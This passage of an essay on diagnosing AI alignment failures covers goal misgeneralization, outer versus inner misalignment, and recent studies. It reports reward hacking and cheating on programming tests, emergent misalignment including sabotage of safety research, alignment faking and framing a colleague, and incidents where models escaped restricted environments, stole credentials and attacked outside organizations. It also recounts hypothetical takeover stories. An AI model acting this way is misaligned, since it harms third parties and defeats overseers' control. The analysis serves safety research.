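Suppose the agent that learned to seek colourless gems keeps this concept alongside its new model of physics. It may discover an easily made transparent crystal and produce large amounts of it. The designers would then see a misgeneralization that was present from the start, since an agent that had learned to value diamonds would have kept making diamonds. But if the new world model replaces the old concepts, the part of the network that drove the agent's decisions may no longer respond to anything. The gem-seeker and the agent that values diamonds would then both lose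 their goals, so there would be an ontological crisis in addition to the gem-seeker's misgeneralization.

Turner's story gives some reason to expect the concept of diamond to survive. The concept helps the agent earn every reward, so training keeps reinforcing it, and a capable agent would later want to preserve it. However, Turner lists "catastrophic ontological shift" among the open questions. His example is an agent that believes it is a robot and then discovers that it is running on a server farm. The discovery changes the agent's model of itself but not its physics, and makes it unclear what being near a diamond means.

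For the detector agent, the outcome depends on what the detector takes as input. If it scores camera images, new physics doesn't change its input, so there is no ontological crisis, but the agent gains more ways to make decoys and the Goodhart effect gets worse. If the detector reads the agent's world model, for instance its list of atoms, switching to a nuclear model gives it input it was never designed for. A hand-written formula might return zero, but a neural network that accepts the input will return some number, and the agent will pursue whatever makes that number largest. Even a detector that was perfect on atoms could fail this way, so the ontological crisis is a separate failure from the Goodhart effect, though optimizing the meaningless score makes the result worse.

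In the vault example, replacing the predictor could break the honest reporter (the direct translator) and leave the dishonest one (the human simulator) working. The direct translator depends on what each of the predictor's variables means, while the human simulator needs only the actions and the footage. Christiano and colleagues considered using this difference to favour reporters that work with few predictors. But a human simulator could also pass that test by memorizing the current predictor and giving nonsensical answers with any other.

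## Contraception, felled trees and pull requests: cases where researchers disagree

Researchers also disagree about what to call some failures even when they agree on the facts. Examples include people using contraception, a simulated woodcutter that cleared its own forest, and a hypothetical coding assistant that enslaves its reviewers. Most of these disagreements are about what counts as the objective and when training ended.

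### Contraception and natural selection

Natural selection favoured human genes that left more copies of themselves, whether through a person's own children or through relatives. Biologists call this kind of success *inclusive genetic fitness*. If we treat evolution as a training process, fitness is the design objective and our ancestors' world is the training environment. The process produced people who want sex and affection, but few who want fitness for its own sake. Wanting sex led our ancestors to have children, but contraception lets people have sex without having children.

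Contraception is usually read as a case of goal misgeneralization. On this reading, the feedback was correct, because only actual reproduction counted. People are as competent as ever, but they use their competence for something other than fitness, so their fitness is lower than it could be.

In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), John Wentworth instead calls contraception a failure of the outer objective and offers masturbation as a true inner failure. He considers an objective good only if every system that does well on it in training would also do well in deployment, so the objective includes the training environment. Evolution optimized for fitness in the ancestral environment, which is a poor proxy for fitness in the modern one.

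For comparison, Wentworth describes a virus that evolved among the rodents of one Pacific island and spreads badly on the mainland. The virus has no goals, so it can't have learned a wrong one, and the change of environment is the only remaining explanation for its failure.

Some invented numbers show how he separates the two human examples. They give the average number of children that people with each disposition raise.

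| Disposition | Before contraception | With contraception |
|---|---|---|
| Wants sex | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Wants sex and sometimes masturbates | 3.99 | 1.99 |
| Wants descendants | 4.00 | 6.00 |

People who simply want sex had the best possible score in the old environment and do badly in the new one, so Wentworth blames the objective. People who also masturbate fell slightly short even in the old environment, where they already had the opportunity. Evolution just hadn't removed the waste. (A commenter guessed that masturbation might have raised fitness by clearing out old sperm, in which case it would be no failure at all.)

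The argument applies to any trained system. Suppose training looks for the policy with the highest total reward, averaged over the training situations. If it produces a badly behaved policy, either that policy is the best by this measure and the measure was wrong, or the optimization failed to find the best policy. So even an AI that behaves well in training only to avoid correction, and later turns on its designers, is an outer failure if it earned the maximum reward.

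Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the distinction between outer and inner alignment, and Richard Ngo, who later wrote *Outer vs inner misalignment*, disagreed in the comments. One objection was that training never matches deployment exactly, so almost every failure after deployment would count as an outer alignment failure. Hubinger's definition considers only the reward function, which is right if every policy that is optimal for it behaves well, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, including deployment data. Fitness meets this definition because a person who maximized fitness today would not let contraception reduce it.

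Wentworth objected that unlimited data doesn't make the environment irrelevant. His example is a system that predicts cancer from medical scans. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain scan have cancer at the training hospital, but only 40% elsewhere. The best answer in training is "cancer", which is wrong for most patients with that scan elsewhere, however often the system has seen it. Hubinger's remedy for agents is to ask which policy is best in the environment the agent will meet, and Wentworth accepted this as a valid definition.

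In an update, Wentworth attributed most of the dispute to definitions. His opponents used "inner" for errors of generalization and "outer" for the reward function alone. He called this division reasonable but the names misleading.

The usual label seems more helpful here because it points to the right repair. Breeding people to maximize fitness despite contraception would require making contraception available during selection, but it would not require redefining fitness. Wentworth's argument does identify a case that this repair would not fix. People could always masturbate, so if masturbation lowers fitness, only more selection would remove it.

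In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith imagines something like this repair, with selection continuing for a vastly longer time while technology stays at its present level. People might come to value fitness itself, or something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible. Or they might instead have unrelated long-term goals and pursue fitness only to gain power for those goals. In either case, they would probably stop using contraception in ways that reduced their fitness, so the repair could remove the behaviour without producing the intended goal.

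Contraception is a case of misgeneralization only if we treat evolution as the trainer, but the analogy also permits another training signal. Within a lifetime, people learn from their brains' reward circuits, which respond to sex with or without contraception. If we count that response as the design objective and fitness as the intended one, sex with contraception scores high on a flawed measure, as in specification gaming. It could even be a causal Goodhart effect, because people developed contraceptives partly to break the link between sex and having children.

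### The agent that felled every tree

In Tree Gridworld, an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. It earns 1 for each tree it chops down. The tree disappears, and the chance that a new one appears depends on how many are left. With n trees, where n is less than ten, the chance is

r = max( 10⁻⁶, 0.3 · log(1 + n) / log 11 ).

With nine trees left, r is about 29%, so a new tree appears every three or four steps. With one tree left, r is about 9%, and with none it is one in a million. Clearing the grid gives the agent a reward of about 10. If it could keep nine trees standing and chop each new one, it would get the same reward in about 35 steps and could continue indefinitely.

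The agent learned while it acted, in 256 copies of the grid that never reset. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything. As it improved, its reward rose, but it kept chopping even when only one to three trees were left, until most of the grids were bare. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to spare the last trees. By the end it chopped readily only when at least seven trees were standing.

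To follow this change, Shah and colleagues measured the agent's *affinity* for trees:

affinity = (agent's reward − random policy's reward) / (greedy policy's reward − random policy's reward).

If a random policy earns 20 and one that always goes for trees earns 100, an agent that earns 40 has an affinity of 0.25. The researchers measured affinity separately for each number of trees. In the final stage, it was near zero with six trees or fewer and rose sharply at seven.

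Whether the deforestation counts as goal misgeneralization depends on where training ends. The experiment has no separate test, so Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as its training. Until just before the trees ran out, the agent had always been too slow to use them up, and chopping faster had always earned more reward. That experience was consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". The agent then competently did something close to the first.

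The follow-up post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* extends the point to other systems that keep learning. Continued learning may not correct such a system, because its actions might stop the learning, for instance if it runs a copy of itself on a server that its trainers don't control.

A reader of the post judged the agent by its behavior at the end of the run, when it had learned restraint. The reader therefore called the deforestation a capability failure and was impressed that the agent had needed only one mistake to learn.

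A variant of the experiment counts against judging the agent's goal by how the run ends. When Shah and colleagues set the chance of regrowth on a bare grid to zero, the agent still felled every tree and never recovered. Up to the last tree, the agent's situation is essentially the same in both versions. Judging by the end of the run would therefore make the agent's goal when it fells that tree depend on whether trees can grow back later.

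It is less clear whether the agent was capable of restraint when it cleared the grid, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires. Its slow recovery is only weak evidence that it was incapable, because an agent on a bare grid has nothing to practise on. If all 256 grids were bare, a new tree would appear on one of them only about once every 4,000 steps. A better test would be to move the agent to freshly planted grids and see how soon it learned to hold back.

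The designers wanted the highest total reward over time, and the agent eventually learned restraint from the same reward. This weakens the objection that the reward was at fault because the agent earned a point even for the last tree. The objection would be stronger if the training method had counted only rewards from the next few steps, because clearing the grid might then have been the best policy.

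For agents that keep learning, Ngo proposes asking how easily better rewards could have changed the agent's goals in time. A penalty for chopping when few trees were left would probably have saved the forest, so by this standard the case looks like an outer failure. Ngo doesn't say whether "easily" means 10 training updates or 100,000, but he adopts Paul Christiano's suggestion that the answer should depend on how quickly the agent can cause a catastrophe. If trees can't grow back, the feedback has to change the agent's goals before the agent chops down the last one.

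### A quiz about pull requests

A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program's code, which somebody has to approve, or *merge*. In 2022, Shah and colleagues told a story about an AI that learns to write useful pull requests, but whose goal is to get people to click the merge button. It eventually hacks into financial systems, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. They present this as goal misgeneralization, and say they don't expect events to happen as written.

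Rohin Shah later turned a similar story into a quiz, published in January 2023. In the short version, programmers merge a system's useful pull requests, and the system earns a reward for each merge. The programmers judge every request correctly during training. After deployment, the system forces people on "human farms" to spend all day merging changes that add useless print statements. The long version adds that the system noticed it was in training, wrote useful code only to trick the programmers, and was already planning to take over the world.

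Most of the researchers who took this quiz, as mentioned earlier, called the short version outer misalignment and the long version inner misalignment.

These answers are inconsistent because the long version is one way the short version could happen. Anyone who is sure that the long version is inner misalignment therefore has to call the short version either inner or ambiguous.

The researchers might have been giving the most likely answer in each case, and one commenter said they had done roughly that. Shah doubts that this explains most of the answers, because he expects people who hear the short version to find the long one fairly likely. He suggests that people say "outer" when a description focuses on the training process and "inner" when it focuses on the system's reasoning. Some may also treat deliberate deception as a sign of inner misalignment. The researchers changed their minds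 quickly once they discussed the quiz, so it shows only that the terms mislead people who answer quickly.

A consistent answer requires deciding whether the design objective is how useful a programmer judges the code to be or the probability that a programmer merges it. The two are equivalent in training, because the programmers merge exactly the useful requests. They differ on the farm, where the programmers always merge the code even though it is useless.

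Judging the system only by its training feedback avoids that decision, but the result then depends on whether correct feedback rewards all good code or only good code written for good reasons.

| Standard | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: the programmer's judgement of usefulness | Inner | Inner |
| Objective: the probability of a merge | Outer | Outer |
| Correct feedback rewards good code | Inner | Inner |
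| Correct feedback rewards good code written for good reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |
| Most researchers' answers | Outer | Inner |

None of the four standards produces the researchers' answers.

The 2022 story is easier to classify because its developers train a reward model on programmers' comparisons of pull requests. If the reward model takes only the code as input, it would presumably give useless print statements a low score no matter how many people the system had bribed. The system would then be doing badly on its design objective, which supports calling this misgeneralization. In the quiz, the merge itself leads to the reward, so one commenter argued that the reward was never well defined and that both versions are mainly problems of specification.

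Expectations about the system's scope add to the confusion. It seems unreasonable to demand that the reward for a narrow coding tool mention kidnapping, but leaving it out looks like a serious omission if the system can act anywhere in the world.

The repair needed is a reason to call both versions misgeneralization. Suppose the developers decide to give no reward for a forced merge. If the system never forces anyone to merge during training, the new rule makes no difference. To change the system, they would have to change the situations it trains on, or reward it for its reasons as well as its code.

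### Is it worth sorting failures at all?

Shah concludes that researchers should stop trying to sort every failure into outer and inner misalignment. He thinks the labels suit simple cases such as the racing boat and CoinRun, where people agree on how to apply the reward to a new situation. For other systems, he would use the distinction only to organize the work. Developers would first decide what counts as good feedback and build a process that provides it. They would then search for new situations in which the system behaves badly, and correct that behavior by changing the training data or the network's design. Shah would rather discuss the quality of feedback, or information a system has that its overseers lack, than use the words "outer" and "inner".

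Ngo still finds it useful to ask whether the rewards or the system's inductive biases mainly caused a failure. He expects the main cause to be the rewards when deployment resembles training, and the inductive biases when the two are very different. Shah replies that a failure often has no single main cause.

Ngo also accepts that his classification will change as technology improves. If developers learn to reward a network for its internal activity, they will be able to trace more failures to badly set rewards. He welcomes this, because such faults are easier to identify and fix.

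A commenter on the quiz defended the split between outer and inner failures for systems whose rewards depend only on behaviour. Under this definition, a failure is outer only if the system was rewarded during training for doing something its developers didn't want. Both versions of the quiz then count as inner failures, which removes the inconsistency.

The commenter partly concedes that this defence has limits. They consider training on behaviour alone almost certainly a terrible plan, and think the terms lose their meaning once rewards also depend on a system's thoughts. Shah agrees that the definition is meaningful but expects most real failures to be mixtures, and asks how many bad rewards it takes for a failure to count as outer. Even Tree Gridworld is awkward for this test, because the point for felling the last tree rewarded an action the designers didn't want, although the reward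 as a whole favoured what they did want.

Alex Turner criticizes the split between outer and inner alignment as a plan for building AI, in which developers capture what people want in a training objective, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. According to a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), he argues that every step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. One can accept this and still use the labels for diagnosis.

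*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defends separating specification problems from generalization problems because their solutions tend to look very different, though it adds that the two often interact. This is a good reason to keep the labels where they lead to different fixes, as they do for the boat and CoinRun.

### Does "misgeneralization" describe what happens?

Nate Soares objects to the word "misgeneralization" in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). He imagines two AIs that tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. The first cares about making people happy but has a distorted concept of happiness. Once it is powerful enough, it locks everyone in separate cells and pumps them full of opiates. The second has a mixture of goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happened to produce kind behaviour in training. When it becomes more capable, the balance between these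 goals changes, and it spends most of its resources on things that involve little happiness.

Soares points out that these AIs need different repairs. Designers have to correct the concept of happiness in the AI that drugs people, including in extreme cases that never came up in training. With the AI that has mixed goals, they have to get it to care about one particular concept in the first place.

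He finds "misgeneralization" misleading for both AIs, especially the one with mixed goals, and uses contraception to explain why. The primates who invented condoms hardly had a concept of fitness and weren't pursuing fitness, so they had not extended the concept incorrectly.

Soares also worries that treating the two problems as one makes both easier to dismiss. An AI can understand what people mean by happiness without caring about it, but people may assume that the problem will go away once AI is smart enough to understand. Soares notes that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging everyone doesn't count as happiness.

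Several readers defended the term. Steven Byrnes uses "generalization" neutrally, for whatever an agent does in situations other than those it was trained in. For him, the "mis" means only that the programmer wanted something else. Another reader thought the term still suggested that there was one naturally correct way to generalize, and proposed "malgeneralization", though that could sound like "malicious generalization".

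A contributor to Langosco and colleagues' definition objected instead to one of the examples. If the designers reward an AI for making people happy and it does so by keeping them drugged in cells, it may still score well on the training objective, so the problem is misspecification. Another reader said this depends on whether people in those cells really are happy.

Shah and colleagues' definition avoids much of Soares's complaint because it defines goals by behaviour and doesn't require the agent to have a matching concept. On that definition, people who use contraception can be a case of goal misgeneralization even if none of their ancestors had any concept of fitness. But the definition also covers agents that may need different fixes. One reader thought a single wrong goal and a mixture of them differ only in degree, since the AI has the wrong goal either way. Soares's distinction still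 matters to designers who want to know whether teaching an AI a better concept of happiness would change what it does.

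## Language models that answer harmful requests or cheat on tasks

Researchers would have to look inside an AI to find out whether it has one wrong goal or a mixture of several. Outsiders usually can't even see the training data of commercial language models, which makes two of the five questions hard to answer: how the design objective would score a behaviour, and whether the training feedback was right.

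### InstructGPT and the shoplifting question

To make InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 further on human preferences, aiming for a helpful, truthful and harmless model. But when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave a long paragraph of practical advice. GPT-3 had responded to the same question with a list of similar questions, such as how to get out of paying for a car, which would not have helped a shoplifter. The further training had made the model competent at answering questions, including ones its designers would have wanted it to decline.

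Shah and colleagues call this only a possible example of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that training included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if the question is harmless" would have fitted the feedback about equally well. However, OpenAI had told its labellers, who compared answers, to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The labellers may have preferred shoplifting advice to a refusal, in which case the model did what they rewarded. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the labellers had disagreed about such answers, so Shah and colleagues consider the case unresolved.

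The same paragraph of advice could have come from any of these training histories:

| What labellers did with harmful questions | Was the feedback right? | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Saw almost none | Yes, but it didn't cover these questions | Goal misgeneralization |
| Mostly preferred the harmful answer | No | Specification problem |
| Split evenly | It was contradictory | Unclear |
| Mostly preferred a refusal | Yes | Training that failed to teach the preference |

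An even split between labellers is hard to classify. A standard reward model sets the difference between two answers' scores to the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. If 80 of 100 labellers prefer the advice, it scores log(80/20), or about 1.4, higher than the refusal. If 50 do, the difference is zero, and training on this question doesn't push the language model towards either answer. Its response then depends on what it has learned from harmless questions. The result would resemble goal misgeneralization, although the feedback was not correct.

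Another of Shah and colleagues' examples is easier to diagnose because all the relevant feedback is visible. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an arithmetic expression. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", even though the prompt told it to give the result once all values were known. The rule "ask at least one question, then answer" fits all ten dialogues, but none of them rewarded a pointless question.

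### Honest solutions that taught a model to cheat

Programming tasks also seem easy to diagnose, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) investigated whether a model could learn to cheat from examples that contained no cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems and the tests its programs had to pass, including one wrong test for each problem. In one problem, the program had to find the smallest of three numbers, but the wrong test required the answer 20 for 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass only by including a special case for that test, which the researchers counted as a hack.

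They first told the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem, discarded the hacks and checked the rest by machine and by hand, which left 146 honest solutions. Then they deleted the instruction and trained the model on the problems and the honest solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before. When they left the instruction in place during training, the model came to hack less often.

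The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. Half of these texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered a workaround for the faulty test but wrote a correct program. Training taught it to reproduce the whole text, including thoughts about workarounds, in response to a prompt that no longer asked for them.

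The effect depended on the model. GPT-4o also hacked more after training on these texts. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version had hacked often before the training and hacked less after it, though still more than when they were trained with the instruction left in. A reader suggested that a model whose reasoning already involves hacking learns mainly from the honest endings, and expected that much longer training would eventually reduce hacking in GPT-4o-mini too.

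The two standards of correct feedback are more useful here than the usual labels, none of which fits this result well. Every final program met the usual standard, but much of the reasoning failed the stricter one, which also requires the right reasons. The result isn't specification gaming, since no hack ever earned approval. Azarbal and colleagues say it isn't goal misgeneralization either, because the training and test problems came from the same source, so the test did not resolve any ambiguity in the training data.

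The term "perfect labels" is accurate only for the final programs, because the model was also trained to imitate the reasoning. One commenter predicted that the effect would mostly vanish if the model trained on the programs alone, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test. The researchers think their procedure is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack, but the result shows that removing every rewarded hack might not be enough to prevent hacking.

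### When cheating spreads beyond the tests

Models that hack in practice have probably also received rewards for hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else models learn from such rewards. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute and describe its procedure in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The Anthropic researchers used either a prompt or training on invented documents to tell a model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program before it could fail them. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where these tricks worked.

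Models that learned to cheat on programming tests also misbehaved in unrelated situations. They sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*, and other narrow training can also cause it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank.

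Cheating on the tests and misbehaving elsewhere need separate diagnoses. A model that exploits the tests scores high on the design objective, so the cheating is specification gaming. Whether it is also a Goodhart effect depends on the tests. Golechha and colleagues used programming problems with valid tests, and passing was presumably a good sign of a working program until the models found ways around them. The cheating fits the causal type of Goodhart effect, because ending the program early lets a model pass the tests without writing a correct program.

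Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, instead changed the tests to make them wrong. In their 103 problems, passing the tests did not indicate a correct solution even before training. The reward was already a bad proxy, so the cheating was specification gaming without a Goodhart effect.

The spread to other situations is a problem of generalization. In one test that both replications used, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if the firm catches one more human manager breaking the rules. Some models fabricated evidence against a colleague, which training had never rewarded and which would earn nothing in a programming test. But this isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the training feedback was wrong.

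An experiment by Jose and Stastny separates the two faults. They trained the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B until it hacked almost every time. Its misbehaviour elsewhere increased as the hacking began, but not in training runs where it never learned to hack. In other runs, the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable in this case, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to hack, but its scores for other misbehaviour were close to those of models that had never hacked. Since the environment rewarded the same hacks in both cases, the rewards alone cannot explain the spread of misbehaviour, and how the prompt described the hacks seems to have mattered too.

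Training the model beforehand to see reward hacking as useful did not have this protective effect. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. One of them opens with OpenAI's racing boat. The model then endorsed this view, even in debates. Yet after it learned to hack, its average misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models not trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between hacking and misbehaviour.

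### How reliable is the spread?

Golechha and colleagues found a much less regular pattern in models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In most runs where the prompt hinted at the tricks, the models hacked, even though the prompt also told them not to use the tricks. One small model, trained on documents about the tricks, framed its colleague in 65% of tests. But its overall misbehaviour rate was only 12.8%, and a comparison model trained without any working tricks also got slightly worse. The largest model barely changed in the main experiment. Inoculation prompting brought no measurable benefit, perhaps because there was less spread to prevent.

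They also found that a model trained with a KL penalty could still cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, and that this model misbehaved less elsewhere. This fits Azarbal and colleagues' result, since in both studies the reasoning that accompanied an answer seems to have affected what the model learned. The evidence is weak, though, because the penalty also limits other changes to the model.

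Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report that reward hacking on real programming tasks caused no broad misalignment but increased deception and sabotage of oversight. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), training that rewarded hacks raised one model's hacking rate from 3% to 38% on a set of programming problems with impossible tests, but only slightly on two other sets of tasks. Models that had first received training in good character still learned to hack on the programming problems. Adding questions about their principles to about a quarter of each training step did not reduce the hacking, so rewarding good behaviour on some tasks apparently does not cancel the effect of rewarding cheating on others.

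The largest experiment of this kind found more selective misbehavior. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model in 80 environments they knew were hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its restricted computing environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. But the trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or offered no chance to gain reward by misbehaving.

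OpenAI's alignment blog calls this *reward-seeking*: a model forms a belief about what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. Such a model is hard to classify by its score, because stealing the answer key might well satisfy a grader who checks only the answer. Its training history is a clearer guide. In the hackable environments, satisfying the grader earned more reward than doing the task as intended, so the feedback favoured the wrong goal. Adding more environments with the same flaw would have strengthened that goal.

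Fixing the tests removes the reward for cheating, and so prevents the other misbehaviour that the model would learn from it. Inoculation prompting leaves the cheating in place and at best limits that other misbehaviour, so it is a backup for flaws in the tests that developers have failed to find.

### Models that broke into real systems

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during four security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find secret information in the systems of a fictional company. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured, and the model reached the real internet.

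Anthropic's first account, in July, attributed the attacks largely to the models' false beliefs, since their reasoning often described the outside systems as part of a simulation. *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) withdrew that explanation in September. It attributes the incidents to *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also concedes that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

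To test the explanations, its researchers edited the records of three incidents and let the models continue from various points.

| Model | What its reasoning assumed | Change with little or no effect | Change that stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | More signs that the systems were real | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet |
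| Internal research model | The internet was a replica | A neutral sentence in its reasoning | A sentence in its reasoning that the environment was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | A record of a long-established business | A note from the operator forbidding access |

A false belief that its environment was simulated best explains the research model's behaviour. It backed off in every replay where the researchers added a sentence to its reasoning saying the environment was real, and in none where the added sentence said it was simulated. But the belief was not an innocent mistake, because the model had interpreted only 31% of the evidence as a sign of the real internet during the incident, while another copy that judged each piece separately interpreted 66% that way.

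The gap was far wider for Mythos 5. Separate copies judged 79% of the outputs it had received to be signs of a real system, but it clearly acknowledged only 1% in its reasoning during the incident. Adding stronger evidence at one decision point raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the systems might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it attacked in about 45% of replays either way. If a false belief had been driving the attacks, weakening that belief should have reduced them. Only the plain statement stopped the original line of attack, and the model still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those replays.

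Opus 4.7 did not have the false belief. In 89% of answers to follow-up questions, it correctly stated that the target was a real company. It assumed it had permission because the company was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional one. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, it acknowledged every time that it had none.

A separate incident is also evidence that the misconfiguration does not explain everything. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorized actions.

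Recklessness, in different forms, fits more of the evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a configuration error prevented it from stopping, and it went on to attack an outside system. When the instructions offered a way to stop without penalty, the research model also abandoned its task in every replay, within four turns of losing its target. These models kept working on a task when they had no way to end it and gave too little weight to the harm this might cause, but attacking strangers did not seem to be their goal.

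Mythos 5's tendency to continue what it was already doing also contributed. When reminded which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. A stable goal of attacking outsiders would not explain why the same instruction lost its effect so quickly.

### Was it a misgeneralized goal?

Calling the models reckless describes what they did, but doesn't explain how training produced that behavior. Misgeneralization could be part of the explanation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure will usually be right during training. A habit of treating simulated harm as acceptable doesn't hurt outsiders during training either. On the real internet, these two habits together lead to attacks on actual organizations.

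Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions because its surroundings were simulated, which in those cases was true. Anthropic found no single root cause, but many of these episodes involved faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged it consistently.

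A comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 gives better evidence about the repair. Anthropic trained both from the same partly trained model, but one version got more environments that teach appropriate limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the starting model averaged about 5.2, the released version 4.1, and the version with the extra environments 2.8. Training on more situations that distinguish "complete the task" from "complete the task within its limits" therefore helped, as a diagnosis of misgeneralization would predict.

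A specification problem may have contributed too. In a simplified simulation of a different attack, a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed rewards attacked the outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models tested did. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to escape restricted environments.

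The evidence therefore best supports describing the behavior as reckless pursuit of the task, sustained in part by biased reasoning. Goal misgeneralization could plausibly explain how some of it arose, but confirming this would require knowing that the relevant training feedback was correct, and Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the environments in question. Newer models do better but are still not reliable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was correct.

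### Looking for an ontological crisis in a language model

Mythos 5 had a false belief about its surroundings, not an ontological crisis. It had the concepts of real and simulated systems, but it mistook real systems for simulated ones. Its task, finding the secret information, meant the same thing in either case. One plain sentence was usually enough to stop the original attack, just as a geological report would be enough to correct a diamond maximizer that had overlooked an asteroid full of graphite. An agent whose goal had lost its meaning would need the goal translated into new terms, and a correction stated in the old terms could not do that.

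The same applies to agents that lose track of events. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested language agents on long tasks in which the researchers knew the true state of the world at every step. As the tasks became more demanding, success dropped sharply within a narrow range of difficulty. The agents' picture of the world went wrong before their actions became invalid, and stronger models showed the same drop, but later. The "collapse" left these agents with false beliefs about the state of a world, not a new account of what it consists of. If they then stop acting competently, this is a capability failure.

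Wang and colleagues' work suggests that a model's underlying concepts survive emergent misalignment, even though its apparent values change broadly enough to make an ontological crisis look more plausible here. They trained a tool to pick out recurring patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity, using text from the model's original training data. One pattern corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in models trained on bad advice. Since the same pattern affected behaviour before and after the extra training, that training probably made an existing concept more influential instead of replacing the model's ontology.

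Reported cases of an ontological crisis in a trained language model are hard to find. The nearest candidate may be *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), which trains models to use "I" for different things. One version of a model learns to use "I" for its file of trained parameters, and another for its whole family of related models. A goal such as "avoid being deleted" would then mean something different for each version. Deleting one file would end the first version's "I", but the second version's "I" would survive in the rest of the family.

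Even this would not be a crisis as the experiment is set up. The training gives "I" a new meaning and rules about what "I" can survive, so a goal that mentions "I" would have a settled meaning again. A crisis would require the old meaning to disappear without a replacement. To demonstrate one, researchers would have to find the concept on which a model's goal depends, show that further training had removed or reorganized that concept, and show that the model was still competent but no longer pursued the goal. The diagnosis would be hard to dispute if they could then get the model to pursue the goal again by linking the goal to the model's new concepts, without teaching the model any new facts or changing what it was rewarded for.
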